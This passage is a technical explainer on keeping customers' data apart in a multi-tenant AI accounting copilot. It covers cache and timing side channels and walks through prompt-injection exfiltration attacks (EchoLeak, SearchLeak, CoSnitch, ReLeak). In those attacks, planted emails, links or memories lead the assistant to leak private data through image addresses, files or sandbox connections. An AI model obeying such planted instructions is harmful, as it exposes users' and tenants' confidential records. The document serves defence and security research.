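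Asking staff for consent before a document is used is still a better check than asking them to review a draft. A bookkeeper who sees "use the cash forecast in a reply to Dunmore Timber?" has a fair chance of refusing, but a date in a polite email gives no warning. The company could also let staff approve in advance the fields that suppliers may see, such as payment dates. Bhatt and colleagues rely on argument and example, and don't report success rates for the attack or measure how often their rule would stop a useful reply.

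### Models trained on restricted documents

A company can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on the company's own documents. The model may then repeat or paraphrase them without any search, so a retrieval filter can't prevent this. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose letting people use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data.

This forces a choice between more documents and more users. Suppose three people at Alder have these permissions:

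| | Price list | Supplier contracts | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bookkeeper | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clerk | Yes | No | No |

Only the director can use a model trained on everything, while all three people can use one trained only on the price list. The director and the bookkeeper can use a model trained on the price list and the contracts. Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination with the most pairs of a person and a document. Here that is the model trained on the price list and the contracts, which gives four pairs (two people and two documents), while each of the others gives three.

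Finding the best combination is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list already in use, they find every document that everyone on the list may read, then add to the list anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a customer's data.

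By the same rule, nobody at Alder or Birch could use a model fine-tuned on both companies' contracts. The accounting company would need to fine-tune a separate model for each customer, or train on neither customer's data and use search to retrieve the documents.

Outdated permissions are harder to fix in a fine-tuned model than in a search index. If the director bars the bookkeeper from one contract, the company can update a label in the index within seconds. It can't easily remove that contract from the model, so it has to end the bookkeeper's access to the model or train a new one. Bhatt and colleagues leave permissions that change or are incorrect to future work. Customers with frequent staff changes would probably do better with search.

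### A separate model for each tenant

If sharing causes the leaks, a provider could give each tenant its own running copy of the model and its own vector database. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*. Their tenants were three departments of one simulated company: human resources, finance, and research and development.

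The researchers asked each department's model for other departments' secrets, such as salaries, and no prompt succeeded. They don't report how many prompts they tried, but the number matters little because a model that has never received the salary records can't reveal them.

Zhang and colleagues had more success attacking the surrounding infrastructure. In 35 attempts to guess or obtain database credentials, they got into two tenants' vector databases. Of the 20 log entries they examined that a tenant could see, two contained leaked material. They combine these results into a defence success rate of 92%.

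That figure mixes login attempts with log entries, and it may make the database result look better than it is. If this test used the same three tenants as the main experiment, the researchers got into two of the three databases. An attacker needs to guess a password correctly only once, so the share of failed guesses isn't a good measure of safety.

Separate models are also expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the hardware for one large model costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 each, the accounting company would spend $100 million on models for 5,000 customers. Arceo and Narsing argue that tenants can safely share one model if only authorized documents enter its input, so the provider pays for the capacity it uses rather than for a separate model for each customer.

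Extra copies of the model wouldn't have prevented either leak that Zhang and colleagues found. Stronger credentials would have protected the databases. The logs need the same tenant filter as the document index, because a log that records prompts and retrieved chunks is another shared store of customers' text.

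## Can caches, memory and response times reveal other customers' data?

Besides logs, a copilot keeps results it may need again in a cache, because running a large model twice for the same work is slow and expensive. Each cached item has a key, which the system compares with a new request to decide whether to return the item. If the key doesn't identify the tenant, the system can answer a request from Alder with an item stored for Birch.

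| Kind of reuse | What it stores | What decides who gets it back | What another customer could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer cache | Finished replies | The question's wording or meaning, plus any tenant or user in the key | The reply itself |
| Key-value cache | The model's calculations for the opening of a prompt | The exact opening, plus any tenant value in the key | Whether someone recently sent the same opening |
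| Assistant memory | Facts about users and their past work | The user's identity, or a search of the store | The remembered facts |

Answer caches and memory can leak data directly by showing one customer another customer's record. A key-value cache never shows anyone the stored text, but a reply that starts sooner than usual suggests that the cache had a match. This timing difference is a side channel, which reveals information through a system's behavior rather than its output.

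### The ChatGPT outage of March 2023

The best-known direct leak from a cache happened in ChatGPT, though the language model had little to do with it. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to redis-py, the open-source library that connected the servers to Redis.

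The library reused a pool of connections, and each connection delivered replies in the order of the requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and an unrelated request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the type the server expected, the user saw someone else's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

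Some users saw titles from another user's chat history. The bug may also have exposed the billing details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who used ChatGPT in a certain nine-hour period. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believes very few people's details reached someone else, because a subscriber had to open a certain account page or a misdirected email to see them. It gives no figure for the chat titles.

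The servers requested the right record but received the wrong reply, so putting the user's identity in the cache key would not have prevented this. OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that data from the cache matches the user who requested it. The accounting company could store the tenant in each cached record and compare it with the tenant in the sign-in token before using the record. The same comparison on database rows would catch a reused connection that still had Alder's setting when Birch's request arrived.

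### Stored answers

Suppose Birch's manager asks the copilot, "How much do we owe Norwell Packaging?" and it answers £960. An hour later, Alder's bookkeeper asks the same question. If the cache key is just the question, the bookkeeper also gets £960. That discloses Birch's debt, and it is wrong for Alder, which has paid its Norwell invoice. This leak requires no attack, and the filters on the database and the document index don't prevent it because the copilot answers the bookkeeper from the cache without querying either.

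A semantic cache matches more questions because it converts each one into an embedding, as document search does, and returns a stored answer if the new question is similar enough to an earlier one. "What's our balance with Norwell?" could then bring up Birch's £960 too. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft are among the providers that have adopted semantic caching.

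Requiring a closer match doesn't solve the problem. *Safety as Computation* (2026) proves that at any threshold short of a perfect match, a semantic cache can give a tenant an answer derived from data that the tenant isn't allowed to use. In its example, two tenants' queries both produce the text "Balance: $247.50", but only one of them requires access to personal data. The tenant who wrongly receives the cached answer would have received the same text from its own query, so the example breaks a rule but does little harm. The reasoning still applies to harmful cases, because similarity measures what a text means, not whose data went into it.

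Zhang and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate for reused answers. Suppose the cache responds to 60% of questions, but its stored answer would be right for only 45%. The share of reused answers that are wrong is then at least

1 − 0.45 / 0.60 = 25%

A multi-tenant copilot should expect to do badly on this measure, since "we" means a different company for each customer.

In their main experiment, an attacker worded a question so that its embedding nearly matched that of a victim's question. The victim then received the false answer stored for the attacker. The attack had a hit rate of 86%. A shared answer cache can therefore deliver an attacker's text to other customers as well as leak their data.

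The accounting company should keep a separate answer cache for each tenant. Within a tenant, it also needs a separate cache for each user wherever permissions differ, or the warehouse clerk could receive a payroll answer that the copilot prepared for a director. It can safely share answers that use no customer data, such as how to reset a password.

### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Some assistants also keep memories between conversations. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of assistant memory, describes these memories as a set of statements about one user, such as preferences and past facts. Many systems add the whole set to the model's input with every new question. If the server mixes up two users, it puts one person's memories into the other's prompt.

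Other systems search a shared pool of memories, which raises the same problem as shared document search. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between users to a pooled search that returned other people's entries. In tests with invented users, this kind of leak could be blocked by separate stores, a filter by owner, or an ownership check on the returned entries.

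These measures don't help if the developer shares memories on purpose. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal unpublished work.

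*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes ShareMem, a system that shares reusable experience between users but keeps their preferences separate. It says real deployments should have appropriate consent and safeguards against unintended sharing.

In business, experience is hard to separate from private information. Suppose the copilot learns from Birch's letters that Norwell Packaging gives a discount to customers who threaten to leave. That is reusable experience, and Alder would want it. It names neither Birch nor an invoice, but Birch would probably want to keep it private. The accounting company would do better to share only lessons about its own software, such as which report answers a tax question.

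### Reused calculations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it calculates numbers called keys and values, which it needs when it processes later tokens. (These keys are unrelated to the key that identifies a cached item.) The numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so prompts that start the same way produce the same numbers until they first differ, as *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) explains. A server can store these numbers in a key-value cache and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way.

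This suits copilots, whose prompts usually begin with the same long instructions. It also saves money. Fahey (2026) notes in *CacheProbe* that OpenAI discounts cached input for its GPT-5 models by 90%.

But if a user sends a long text and the reply starts unusually early, someone else on the same cache has probably sent the same opening recently. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 model providers for this effect in September and October 2024. In the test for sharing between customers, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers measured the time to the first token in 250 such replies and in 250 replies to fresh random prompts. They counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

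They found caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the affected model was an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said.

Average precision in detecting cached prompts from response times was mostly around 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but it fell to chance level for very short prompts. After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

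### Guessing a prompt piece by piece

Confirming a known text can already do harm. A competitor with a leaked contract could check whether anyone had recently given it to the model. Recovering an unknown text is worse, and it becomes feasible if the attacker can confirm a guess piece by piece. Suppose a phrase has four words, with 50 candidates for each. If the attacker can test only whole phrases, there are

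50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6,250,000 possibilities

If the attacker can confirm each word before moving on to the next, the most it can take is

50 + 50 + 50 + 50 = 200 guesses

A key-value cache can give this kind of feedback because it matches a prompt up to the first difference, so a guess with one more correct word reuses slightly more stored computation.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *I Know What You Asked* that this can work under favourable conditions. They ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, on a single graphics processor. They used the order of the replies as their signal, because SGLang first served the requests that matched the longest stored opening. When they knew a prompt's template, they succeeded 99% of the time in recovering the details a user had filled in. They succeeded 98% of the time in recovering the template when they knew the details, and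 95% of the time when they knew neither.

These rates include partial recoveries. The researchers fully recovered only 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts when they knew nothing in advance. Background knowledge helped a great deal. One piece of the word "Frankish" took 4,093 requests without it and 24 with it. With a known health template, they recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 requests.

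Wu and colleagues assumed the attacker knew how the server ordered its work, and they used the same model as the server to suggest likely words. The recovered prompts became shorter once more than 200 simulated users competed for memory. They didn't test a public cloud, where a guess may go to a machine that doesn't hold the victim's prompt. ByteDance acknowledged the problem, and the researchers were still discussing changes with SGLang's developers when the paper was published.

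Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts from commercial services and failed. They couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the attacker's own guess enters the cache and looks like a match the next time. Mistakes also accumulate, so an attacker who picks the right word 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

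Caches that work in blocks of several tokens make guessing harder still. With 50 candidates for each word, an attacker who can confirm two words at a time needs up to 2 × 50², or 5,000, guesses for the four-word phrase. An attacker who can only confirm all four together needs up to 6.25 million. But this protection is weak when a template supplies most of a block, because one unknown word takes at most 50 guesses.

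### One key for many customers

Many providers now keep a separate cache for each organisation. However, the accounting company sends both Alder's and Birch's prompts under its own key, so the model provider treats the two customers as one organisation.

Fahey tested this situation in late 2025 with OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its customers' requests on to model providers. Fahey found no sharing between accounts that contacted OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly. When the requests went through OpenRouter under its own credentials, all three providers reused work across accounts, though OpenAI did so in only 4.8% of requests. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey got no response after granting access.

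*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways and found that none gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. With a shared credential, all five allowed reuse between customers at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the 28 popular OpenRouter models the study also looked at, 12 showed reuse between accounts, one did not, and 15 were inconclusive or untested.

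They then succeeded where Gu and colleagues had failed. On one commercial service, they recovered an eight-word sequence sent from their own second account, choosing each word from four candidates. They didn't need timing, because the service reported how many tokens came from the cache. They needed 32 guesses to find the sequence among 65,536 possibilities, although checks brought the total to 258 requests.

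That is an advance, but the list of candidates was very short. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. Two attempts with eight candidates stopped early because one reply in each showed no reuse. The researchers controlled the victims' accounts in all these tests of commercial services, so the results show that the leak is possible but not that anyone has used it against a customer.

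The accounting company can't easily give each tenant its own provider account. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers buy extra organisations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so 5,000 tenants would have to share workspaces, 50 to each.

An ordinary copilot user controls less of the prompt than a gateway customer, who can write all of it, and the copilot doesn't have to show token counts. But if the user's question comes right after the shared instructions in the prompt, a patient user could still time the replies to learn whether someone had already asked the same question.

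### Can the provider hide the time it saves?

Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. Customers would no longer get faster replies, but the provider would still save computing time.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that a cache match also changes the timing of other requests. When the server skips work for one request, the requests waiting behind it start sooner. On an otherwise idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect a match by timing their own later requests, even if the provider perfectly disguises the response time of the one that matched.

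The researchers measured this as advantage, the rate of correct "cached" verdicts minus the rate of false ones. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. On a server running at up to half its capacity with realistic traffic, a single test scored 0.98 or more for texts of at least 256 tokens. Sending requests to four servers in turn, regardless of what each had cached, cut the score for a 1,024-token text to 0.11 or less, but it would also reduce how often honest customers' requests could reuse the cache.

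Even an accurate test can mislead an attacker who tries many unlikely texts. If only one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, a positive result could be right as little as 14% of the time, based on the researchers' figures. Their attack can also only confirm texts that the attacker already has.

Random delays have to be long to work. An earlier proposal added noise of about 20 milliseconds, which left the attacker's advantage above 0.98. Cutting that advantage to 0.1 required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, 9 to 16 times the time difference the attacker was trying to detect, so customers would be better off without the cache.

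Sun and Xiao also prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. If Birch's text makes Alder's replies faster, Alder can observe the difference. Hiding that difference from everyone removes Alder's benefit, so only the provider can gain. They therefore recommend separate caches for customers who don't trust each other.

Other defences try to detect the attacker. *Mirage* (2026) looks for bursts of nearly identical questions, each with a different name, which ordinary users rarely send. This could slow down an attacker who needs hundreds of guesses, but one who needs only a single guess may finish before the system reacts.

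Separate caches don't stop every side channel. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes work by Weiss and colleagues on assistants that sent each token in its own encrypted packet. Packet sizes revealed token lengths, which the researchers used to reconstruct 29% of responses and infer the topic of 55%. The attacker has to watch the victim's network traffic but doesn't need an account with the provider.

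### What separate caches cost

A copilot sends the same instructions for everyone, so giving each user a separate cache may lose more of the benefits of caching than Gu and colleagues expected. They reasoned that different users rarely send prompts with long matching openings, which may be true of people writing their own prompts. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with a medium-sized model and 8.3% to 38.9% with a larger one. Sun and colleagues replayed real chat requests behind the long instructions that coding agents use, and estimated that full separation would cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything.

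Most of that extra work is recalculating instructions that aren't secret. The provider can share the cached results for those instructions between customers and keep the rest separate. *CachePrune* (2026) tries to identify the sensitive parts of each prompt and share everything else, but this protects customers only if it recognises those parts correctly. Software may classify an invoice amount as harmless when Birch considers it sensitive.

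The orchestrator assembles the copilot's prompt, so the developer can have it record where each part came from. It can put the fixed instructions first, then a value unique to the tenant, and then the tenant's data and the user's question. Two tenants' prompts then match only up to that value. Sun and colleagues estimate that splitting prompts this way costs only 1.7% to 2.5% more than sharing everything.

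The server has to derive the value from the signed-in tenant and a secret, so that Alder can't produce Birch's value. The shared part must also be identical for every customer. If the instructions begin with the customer's name or a summary of its accounts, that text belongs after the tenant's value.

Ideally, the model provider would accept the value as a separate field and enforce the split. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, accepts a similar value called a salt, but it applies from the first token, so tenants can't share the cached instructions either. Sun and colleagues found no commercial provider offering customers an enforced field. A developer can instead write the value into the prompt as ordinary text, which typically takes 17 to 24 tokens. In some of Sun and colleagues' tests on local models, adding this text reduced correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 79 or 85,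 though a small trial with a commercial model showed no such effect. The accounting company should therefore test its copilot's answers with the value in the prompt before relying on it.

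## Can planted content carry data out while tenant isolation holds?

Suppose the accounting company gives each tenant separate caches, passes the user's identity to every service, and connects to the database through a role that is subject to the row rules. Suppose too that its copilot can search the bookkeeper's email and show images in its answers.

A stranger sends the bookkeeper an email that mentions late payments and contains a prompt injection telling the copilot to find Alder's cash forecast and send it to the stranger's server. The next morning, the bookkeeper asks which payments are late. The copilot's search finds the email because it matches the question, and the model follows the planted instruction.

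The data can leave through an image. A browser loads an image by requesting its web address, and that address can include extra text, which the server's owner can read. Marketers use the same mechanism to record who has opened their emails.

| Step | What the system checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The copilot retrieves the stranger's email | Whether the bookkeeper may read it | Allowed, because it is in the bookkeeper's mailbox |
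| The copilot retrieves the cash forecast | Whether the bookkeeper may read it | Allowed |
| The database returns invoices | Whether the rows belong to Alder | Allowed |
| The browser requests the image | Often nothing about the data in the address | The stranger receives the forecast |

The stranger could even work for Birch. One tenant would then have another's figures although every tenant filter had worked.

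### EchoLeak

The security company Aim demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 with a planted email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. An employee only had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

An image's address carried the data out. Microsoft's web page let the browser load images only from a list of sites, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. But a Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker. As with the network allowlists that Tenable got past, approving one destination also approved any address that destination would contact on someone else's behalf.

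The attack could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any emails or files that Copilot had retrieved. Copilot could also omit the malicious email from its listed sources, so the employee had little reason to suspect it. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

Aim reported the flaw in January and the fix was in place by June 11, according to Willison's short commentary *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), which has the same title as Ravia's post. The title of The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* refers to this delay. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

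Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Ravia uses "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from outside an organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with more permissions than its user has, which makes the model a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

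### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Two attacks disclosed in 2026 began with a link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link that contained a prompt and led to Microsoft's own site. When an employee clicked it, Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page ran the prompt as if the employee had typed it. A filter that inspected only retrieved emails and documents would have missed the prompt, because it arrived as the user's question.

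The data again left in the address of an image. This time Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the list of permitted sites and fetched the image from the attacker's server. Microsoft's software for neutralising unsafe content acted only on finished answers, but the browser displayed each answer as it arrived. Varonis recommends cleaning the output before the browser displays any of it.

The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw a CVE number on June 4, 2026 and rated it critical. Microsoft had fixed it by the time Varonis published its account on June 15. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no reports of active exploitation.

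Varonis had already used the same kind of link against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Microsoft patched that flaw, called Reprompt, in January 2026. Varonis' research director, Dor Yardeni, says in eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that SearchLeak extended the technique to the business product. Varonis was surprised that it worked there, since businesses are supposed to get extra guardrails.

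Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click attack on Copilot Personal, which users can connect to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and OneDrive. A prompt in the link the user clicked made Copilot search those services and send the data out through its own function for fetching web pages. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. Although Copilot Personal is a consumer product, an employer's data is at risk if an employee has connected a work account.

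The researchers also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. Those instructions applied to every later conversation until the user deleted them. Changing the user's password didn't help, because the attack didn't depend on it.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* says Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers. Varonis saw no evidence of real attacks.

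### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, the EchoLeak team published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team now works for the network security company Cato, which had bought Aim. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as zero-click and says they begin with an email, as EchoLeak did.

Each attack sent data out in a different way. One put data in the address of an image, which Bing then fetched. Another made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link that carried the data. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and contacted the link's address. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Russian for "You don't even have to open the email"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file.

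The last attack used the sandbox where Copilot runs code. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that this sandbox has no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but the researchers sent data directly from it to an outside server. Antipov reports that Microsoft raised its severity score for this flaw from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Agents built in Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

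Cato reported the attacks between July 29 and August 20. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the dates of the fixes, which Microsoft made on its own servers:

| Attack | How the text got in | What the user did | How the data got out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image, fetched through a Microsoft service | By June 11, 2025 |
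| SearchLeak | Link | Clicked the link | Image, fetched through Bing | By June 15, 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Link | Clicked the link | Copilot's web page fetching | August 18, 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Connection from the sandbox | September 17, 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Link in a saved file | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image, fetched through Bing | November 15, 2026 |

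There is no public evidence that anyone used these attacks against a real customer. The assurance is strongest for EchoLeak, because it came from Microsoft, which runs the servers and can search their logs. Faisal's subheading also credits Microsoft with saying that ReLeak affected no customers, but the article's text says only that Cato knew of no affected customers. Cato can't see most customers' traffic, and customers might not notice an attack either, since the request in CoSnitch looked like any other request Copilot makes to fetch a page.

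### Did the fixes generalise?

Microsoft closed the path in each report, but researchers then found similar ones. The link that worked in the consumer product also worked in the business one. SearchLeak used Bing to fetch an image, and so did an attack that Cato reported at least six weeks after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. Emails could still plant instructions more than a year after EchoLeak. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made".

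The number of possible paths helps to explain this. Across the series, text got in through emails, links and web pages, and data got out through images, page fetching, saved files and code. Three ways in and four ways out can form up to

3 × 4 = 12 combinations

Fixing only one combination of a way in and a way out leaves the other 11. Completely closing one way out removes three combinations, because it works no matter how the text got in. But each new function, such as saving files or running code, can add another way out and therefore three more combinations.

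The series is weaker evidence about how good Microsoft's defences are overall. Researchers publish the attacks that work, so nobody outside Microsoft knows how many attempts its filters stopped. Cato also used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. The attacks may have become too hard to find by hand, or automated searching may just have become easy. Either explanation should worry a provider, because attackers can automate their searches too.

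### Other companies' copilots

By June 2025, Willison had seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products. Varonis also found RovoBlast, a flaw in Atlassian's assistant Rovo that took one click on a link to exploit. Varonis points out that Rovo can connect to Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack as well as Atlassian's own products. An assistant with those connections can expose files stored by other companies, and those companies would see requests from an approved application.

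Two of the sandbox flaws described earlier, in ChatGPT's package store and Cowork's proxy, followed the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic each closed the route that let data out, a fix that doesn't depend on the model recognising malicious text.

### Why access rules limit the loss

Delegated access and row-level security don't stop this kind of attack because they control who can read data, and the bookkeeper is allowed to read all the data the attack sends out. Once the invoices are in the model's input, the database can't control where the copilot sends them.

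Access rules limit how much an attacker can take through one victim. Varonis says the attacker in SearchLeak "inherits the victim's access to the organization's data". A copilot acting for Alder's warehouse clerk can expose delivery notes but not payroll, and one acting for the bookkeeper can expose Alder's invoices but not Birch's. But if the copilot queries the database under a service credential for all 5,000 tenants, the same email might expose every customer's invoices. If a director accidentally opens a folder to all staff, the attacker can also take its contents through any employee.

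This limit applies to each victim separately. The accounting company runs the same copilot for everyone, so an email that works at Alder will probably work at Birch. Someone who sent it to one bookkeeper at each of the 5,000 customers could collect data from many of them without crossing a tenant boundary. But each bookkeeper's copilot would have to retrieve the email first, whereas a stolen service credential would work immediately.

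### Better filters

Microsoft uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise prompt injections, to keep malicious text away from Copilot's model. Classifiers are attractive because they don't limit what the copilot can do. The bookkeeper can still ask about any email, and the provider can improve the classifiers whenever it learns of a new attack.

However, Microsoft's classifiers missed the email in EchoLeak, and its protections failed again in all three ReLeak attacks. Ravia gives two reasons why prompt injections are hard to recognise. They can appear in any language, tone or subject, and there are few good collections of real ones for training. Ordinary business email also contains plenty of instructions, so "Please send me the latest figures" could be a normal request from a customer or part of an attack.

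A filter that blocks 99% of malicious emails in a test might still miss nearly every email in a real attack. Anyone can subscribe to the accounting company's product, so an attacker can try different emails in their own tenant until one works, then send only that one to other customers.

Ravia proposes a narrower filter for outside text that refers to inside data. That seems more promising than filtering for anything malicious, because the attack depends on such a reference. But Ravia gives no figures for how well the filter works, and Aim was developing such filters as a product. A supplier who writes "please check this against your records" is also referring to inside data, so the filter would have to let through a lot of honest mail that resembles an attack.

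Filters are still worth having, because they stop careless attacks and can alert the provider to other attacks. But the provider should assume that some malicious text will get through, and limit what that text can do.

### Limits on what a session can combine

The alternative is to prevent any one session from having all three parts of Willison's combination. Ordinary code can enforce this without judging whether a text is malicious. The cost depends on the task:

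| Task | Text from outsiders | Alder's private data | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a stranger's email | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Add up this month's invoice amounts | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Look up the law on late fees | Needed | Not needed | Needed, to fetch web pages |
| Tell a supplier when Alder will pay | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The copilot can do most of these tasks nearly as well with fewer permissions. It can summarise the stranger's email without access to the cash forecast, and add up invoices without loading outside images. It can look up the law in a separate session that has no access to Alder's records.

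Removing outsiders' text from the other sessions would restrict the product much more, because an accounting copilot works mostly with material that outsiders wrote, such as suppliers' invoices, contracts and letters. Removing private data would defeat the product's purpose. The accounting company would therefore do best to block the routes by which data can leave, at least in any session where the copilot has read both an outsider's text and Alder's records.

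The company can block the image route by preventing the copilot's answers from loading any outside images. If it permits some sites, it has to check what they do with requests. Varonis warns that any permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by users is a potential way out, as Bing was. The company can also remove outside links from files the copilot creates and run code in a sandbox with no network connection. ReLeak shows that a developer can believe a way out is closed when it isn't. But a hole in a network block is an ordinary software fault that engineers can find and fix, whereas nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore every malicious instruction.

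The limits also have to cover files and memories that remain after a session. In ReLeak, a saved file sent data out after the conversation had ended. In CoSnitch, the copilot's memory could carry planted instructions into later conversations. If the accounting company blocks outside requests only while the chat is open, it won't block requests the file makes later. If it starts each new session with full permissions but keeps the old memories, the copilot can use those permissions to follow an instruction planted in an earlier email. The orchestrator should therefore record which files and memories came from a session that had read outsiders' text, and apply the same limits when it uses them again.

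Telling a supplier when Alder will pay is the difficult task, because it needs all three parts. The copilot could draft the reply and leave the bookkeeper to send it. This is safer but saves less time, and a busy bookkeeper may not read every draft closely. For a routine question like this, the company could instead offer a fixed function that sends only a payment date, and only to the address already in the supplier's record. If the date must fall within the next 90 days, a planted instruction can only make the copilot send a known supplier one of 90 possible messages, which is enough to hint at a figure but not to send the cash forecast to a stranger.

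## How should a copilot be designed and tested to keep customers apart?

Blocking the routes by which data can leave the copilot limits the damage planted text can do. How far most other failures spread depends on which components customers share, so the accounting company has to decide whether to share each one.

### Silo, pool and bridge

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the term "silo" when each tenant has its own copy of a component, and "pool" when all tenants share one copy and software keeps their data apart. AWS's *The bridge model* describes a mix of the two, such as a shared web server in front of separate applications and databases for each tenant.

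AWS's *Agent deployment models* applies the same terms to AI agents. A router can send Alder's requests to Alder's own agent and everyone else's to a shared one. Because the agents don't depend on how requests are routed, the company can move a customer out of the pool without rewriting anything. However, a mistake in the router could send Alder's question to Birch's agent.

AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP01 Design efficient multitenant agent deployment models* suggests that standard customers share resources and premium customers get their own. It calls separate resources for every tenant wasteful, because shared ones would serve many of them well enough. This advice is mainly about speed, and sorting customers by price makes sense for that purpose. It makes less sense for confidentiality, because a two-person law firm on the cheapest plan may have more damaging secrets than a chain of cafés on the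 most expensive one.

For 5,000 mostly small customers, the choices might look like this:

| Component | Cost and upkeep of one per tenant | Blast radius if a shared one fails | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | Very high for a private copy of a large model | Text passing through at the time | Pool |
| Document index | Moderate, with many indexes to maintain | Every tenant's documents | Bridge: one system, with a partition per tenant |
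| Database | High, with 5,000 to upgrade and back up | Every tenant's invoices | Pool, with silos for a few large customers |
| Sandbox | Memory and start-up time | Files of everyone using it | Silo, one per session |
| Cache | Some repeated computation | Stored answers, or hints about prompts | Bridge: share only the fixed instructions |
| Keys | Little money, but more keys to manage | Everything the key opens | Silo, with keys that expire quickly |
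| Logs | Little storage, but slower fault-finding | Prompts and retrieved text | Silo for customer content, pool for technical data |

Separate keys are probably the best bargain, because they shrink the blast radius of components that remain shared.

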